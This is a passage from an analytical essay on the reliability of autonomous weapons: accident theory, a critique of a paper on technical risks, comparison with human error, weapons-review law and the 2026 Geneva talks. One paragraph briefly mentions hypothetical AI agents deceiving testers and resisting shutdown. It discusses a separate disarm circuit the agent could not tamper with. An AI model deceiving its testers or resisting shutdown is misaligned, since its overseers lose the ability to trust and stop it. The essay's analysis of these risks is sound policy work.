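His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Moisture from a leaky seal shut down two cooling pumps. The emergency cooling could not take over because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure-release valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. Scharre recounts that all this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

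Calling accidents "inevitable" can mislead, because any system with a fixed chance of an accident per use will eventually have one. If an army uses a weapon 10,000 times, an accident is almost certain when the rate is one per 1,000 uses, but the chance is only 1% when the rate is one per million. Perrow's theory does not give this rate. It is also hard to refute, since its defenders can always answer that a system that has had no accidents has not run long enough.

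Perrow did not think that inevitable accidents were enough reason to abandon a technology. He weighed the scale of a possible catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives, and concluded that nuclear power and nuclear weapons should be abandoned, but that airlines and chemical plants should be kept and made safer.

Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity networks. They found that people trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who saw a hazard could halt a landing. Replies to Perrow also often cite the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which the Navy set up after the USS Thresher sank in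 1963 with 129 people on board. No submarine certified under the programme has been lost at sea.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. None of the weapons had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists. But Sagan found a series of near misses, some of them caused partly by extra safeguards, and he mostly sided with Perrow.

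A different objection is that many "normal" accidents had clear warnings. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out that the same kind of valve had stuck open at another American nuclear plant 18 months before Three Mile Island. Tests had likewise shown that the Patriot system misclassified aircraft before its first shootdown of 2003. The second shootdown fits Perrow's theory better because it resulted from a combination of a false track, automatic mode, an ambiguous order and a nearby fighter.

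The good safety records are encouraging for weapons mainly where a crew remains in charge. The crew of a ship's gun can practise daily, notice small problems and switch the gun off. Nobody can do any of this once a loitering munition is operating on its own, so the organisation has to rely on what it does before launch and what it learns afterwards.

### A list of nine technical risks

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, go further than Scharre and conclude that people cannot reliably control these weapons. Their short paper lists nine risks and pairs each with an assumption about testing or control that they consider mistaken, such as the belief that testing ensures predictability.

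They are right that a recogniser trained early in a war becomes less accurate as uniforms and surroundings change, so test results go out of date. They are also right that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure".

Other parts of the paper are weaker because its scenarios are invented and it contains no failure data from a real weapon. In one scenario, an army tells a system to reduce the sound of gunfire, and the system attacks building sites and fireworks. This illustrates a specification fault well, but it does not show how likely such a fault is to survive review and testing.

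Several of the risks, including deceiving testers and resisting shutdown, require a system that pursues goals. A recogniser with fixed parameters only labels pictures and has no plan that a shutdown would interrupt. These risks could matter a great deal if armies put AI agents in charge of drones, but a separate circuit could disarm the warhead without the agent's cooperation, provided the agent could not tamper with the circuit.

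Colijn and Podar want states to regulate the classification algorithm rather than the weapon's outcomes. That would miss much of the risk, because the same program can be far more dangerous along a busy coast than over empty desert. Their paper gives good reasons to distrust broad claims based on tests, but it does not show that every autonomous weapon is uncontrollable.

### Compared with what?

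Human soldiers make mistakes too, and some commit atrocities. If a machine would attack the wrong people less often than soldiers in the same situation, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths. Russia made a version of this claim in September 2026. Its delegate spoke of "big advantages" for compliance with humanitarian law but gave no figures, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

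Comparing autonomous weapons with people is right in principle, but it requires data that armed forces do not publish. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because crashes and mileage are recorded for both. For weapons, researchers would need the number of wrong attacks and the number of engagements, for people and machines facing similar targets in similar places. If aircrews hit the wrong target in one strike in 200, about 600 tests without a wrong attack would show with 95% confidence that a munition is no worse. If the aircrews' rate is one in 2,000, it would take about 6,000 tests. The comparison should also be with whatever the army would otherwise use, which may be a piloted drone rather than a soldier with a rifle. Equal average error rates would not settle whether to use the machines if their mistakes occurred a thousand at a time.

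Defenders also point out that navies have used autonomous guns against missiles for decades. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, accepts that these guns pose a fairly limited risk, because they work on the high seas against missiles with recognisable signatures. Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* reproduces his interview with the news agency AFP, in which he was more worried about loitering munitions that might strike a radar on infrastructure civilians also use.

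The record of older guns such as Phalanx is a good argument against a total ban based on residual faults alone, but it does not show that the risk is acceptable elsewhere. That record includes an accident in 1996, when a Japanese ship's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Land mines are also autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. Armies used them with far fewer limits, and the harm to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines. Judging how far the guns' good record extends would require knowing how many hours each gun spent in automatic mode, what passed within range and how often it fired wrongly.

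Restricting an autonomous weapon can also reduce its military effectiveness. Suppose a requirement for human approval stops 80% of wrong attacks but lets 10% of genuine targets escape. If the weapon is wrong once in 100 attacks, then over 1,000 attacks the requirement prevents eight wrong ones and lets 99 targets escape, or about 12 for each wrong attack prevented. If the weapon is wrong once in 1,000 attacks, about 125 targets escape for each wrong attack prevented. An army therefore cannot judge whether the requirement is worthwhile without a credible bound on the weapon's failure rate. It also needs to measure how many mistakes its operators catch, how many targets escape, and what those targets go on to do.

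### What the law requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons and determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. Türkiye, a military power that has not joined the treaty, told the expert group that each state should follow its own obligations when conducting reviews, according to a United Nations transcript.

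The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would also have states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Retraining the munition's recogniser would probably count as such a modification. Lawyers cannot find hidden faults themselves, so their conclusions depend on the bounds testers place on those faults and on whether the tests resembled the expected use.

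One question for the review is whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Customary law prohibits weapons that forces cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. In the ICRC's reading, a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances.

An unknown fault does not automatically make a weapon indiscriminate. If any chance of hitting the wrong object were enough, every shell and bomb would be illegal, since all of them sometimes miss. In 2007 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić over rocket attacks on Zagreb, finding that the rockets, fired from near their maximum range, were incapable of hitting specific targets. A weapon that usually hits its target and rarely malfunctions is very different from those rockets.

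Under the invented figures used earlier, a munition that attacks wrongly on one desert flight in 100,000 can clearly be directed at a target, but one that mistakes nearly every civilian trailer antenna for a military one cannot be in a region full of such antennas. A failure rate of one in 500 along a busy coast is harder to judge, and no treaty sets an acceptable rate.

The ICRC takes a stricter view of opaque weapons. It considers using a weapon "tantamount to blind firing" if users cannot understand, predict or explain its output. It applies similar reasoning to complex swarms, whose behaviour commanders could know only as probabilities. Gunners also rely on probabilities because shells scatter, but physics keeps nearly all shells close to the aim point, whereas a recogniser's mistake can send a munition to the far side of its permitted area. Statistics can still be an adequate basis for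 using such a weapon if they come from the right conditions and a separate limit caps the harm from the remaining mistakes.

The principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. A commander who sends the munition against a military radar and, because of an unknown fault, destroys the port's radar has probably not committed a war crime, since such crimes generally require intent or knowledge. But the ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, so the commander must still assess every possible strike before launch and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Although nobody can foresee a particular unknown fault, a commander can foresee that a munition tested almost entirely over desert may go wrong over a town.

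Article 57 of the protocol also requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify that targets are military, to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If a piloted drone is available and could destroy the same radar with less risk to the port, the commander should use it. A munition without a radio link cannot be called off, which is a reason to give it a short time limit.

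The ICRC also wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would reduce mistakes that come from outdated information, because a tank stays a military object, whereas a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry commuters in the afternoon. It would not stop a munition from mislabelling a harbour radar as a military one.

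### The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva talks

Since 2015 the ICRC has urged states to agree on limits on autonomous weapons. It wants a treaty to ban those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest. The first ban would exclude most learned recognisers if "sufficiently" means that users must be able to explain every output, but many could be allowed for narrow uses if well-founded failure rates are enough.

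Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States prefers national guidelines to binding international rules. Türkiye also opposes a binding instrument. Austria answered that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

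In August 2026, the ICRC called the requirements on predictability and reliability in the expert group's draft report essential. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The text kept a requirement for human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The group's chair said that the measures for reducing risk still depend on understanding a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. A state can hardly claim to understand those effects without evidence of how often the weapon fails, though the text no longer states this directly.

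The report went to a conference of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 November. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reported that campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that their effort failed.

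Early on 21 November the parties instead agreed that experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text.

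The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. A News reports that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that in October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Such talks produced strong bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the United States and Russia joined neither treaty. Within the convention, the experts have until 2028 to decide whether to restore a reliability requirement and what evidence a state would need to show that its weapons meet it.
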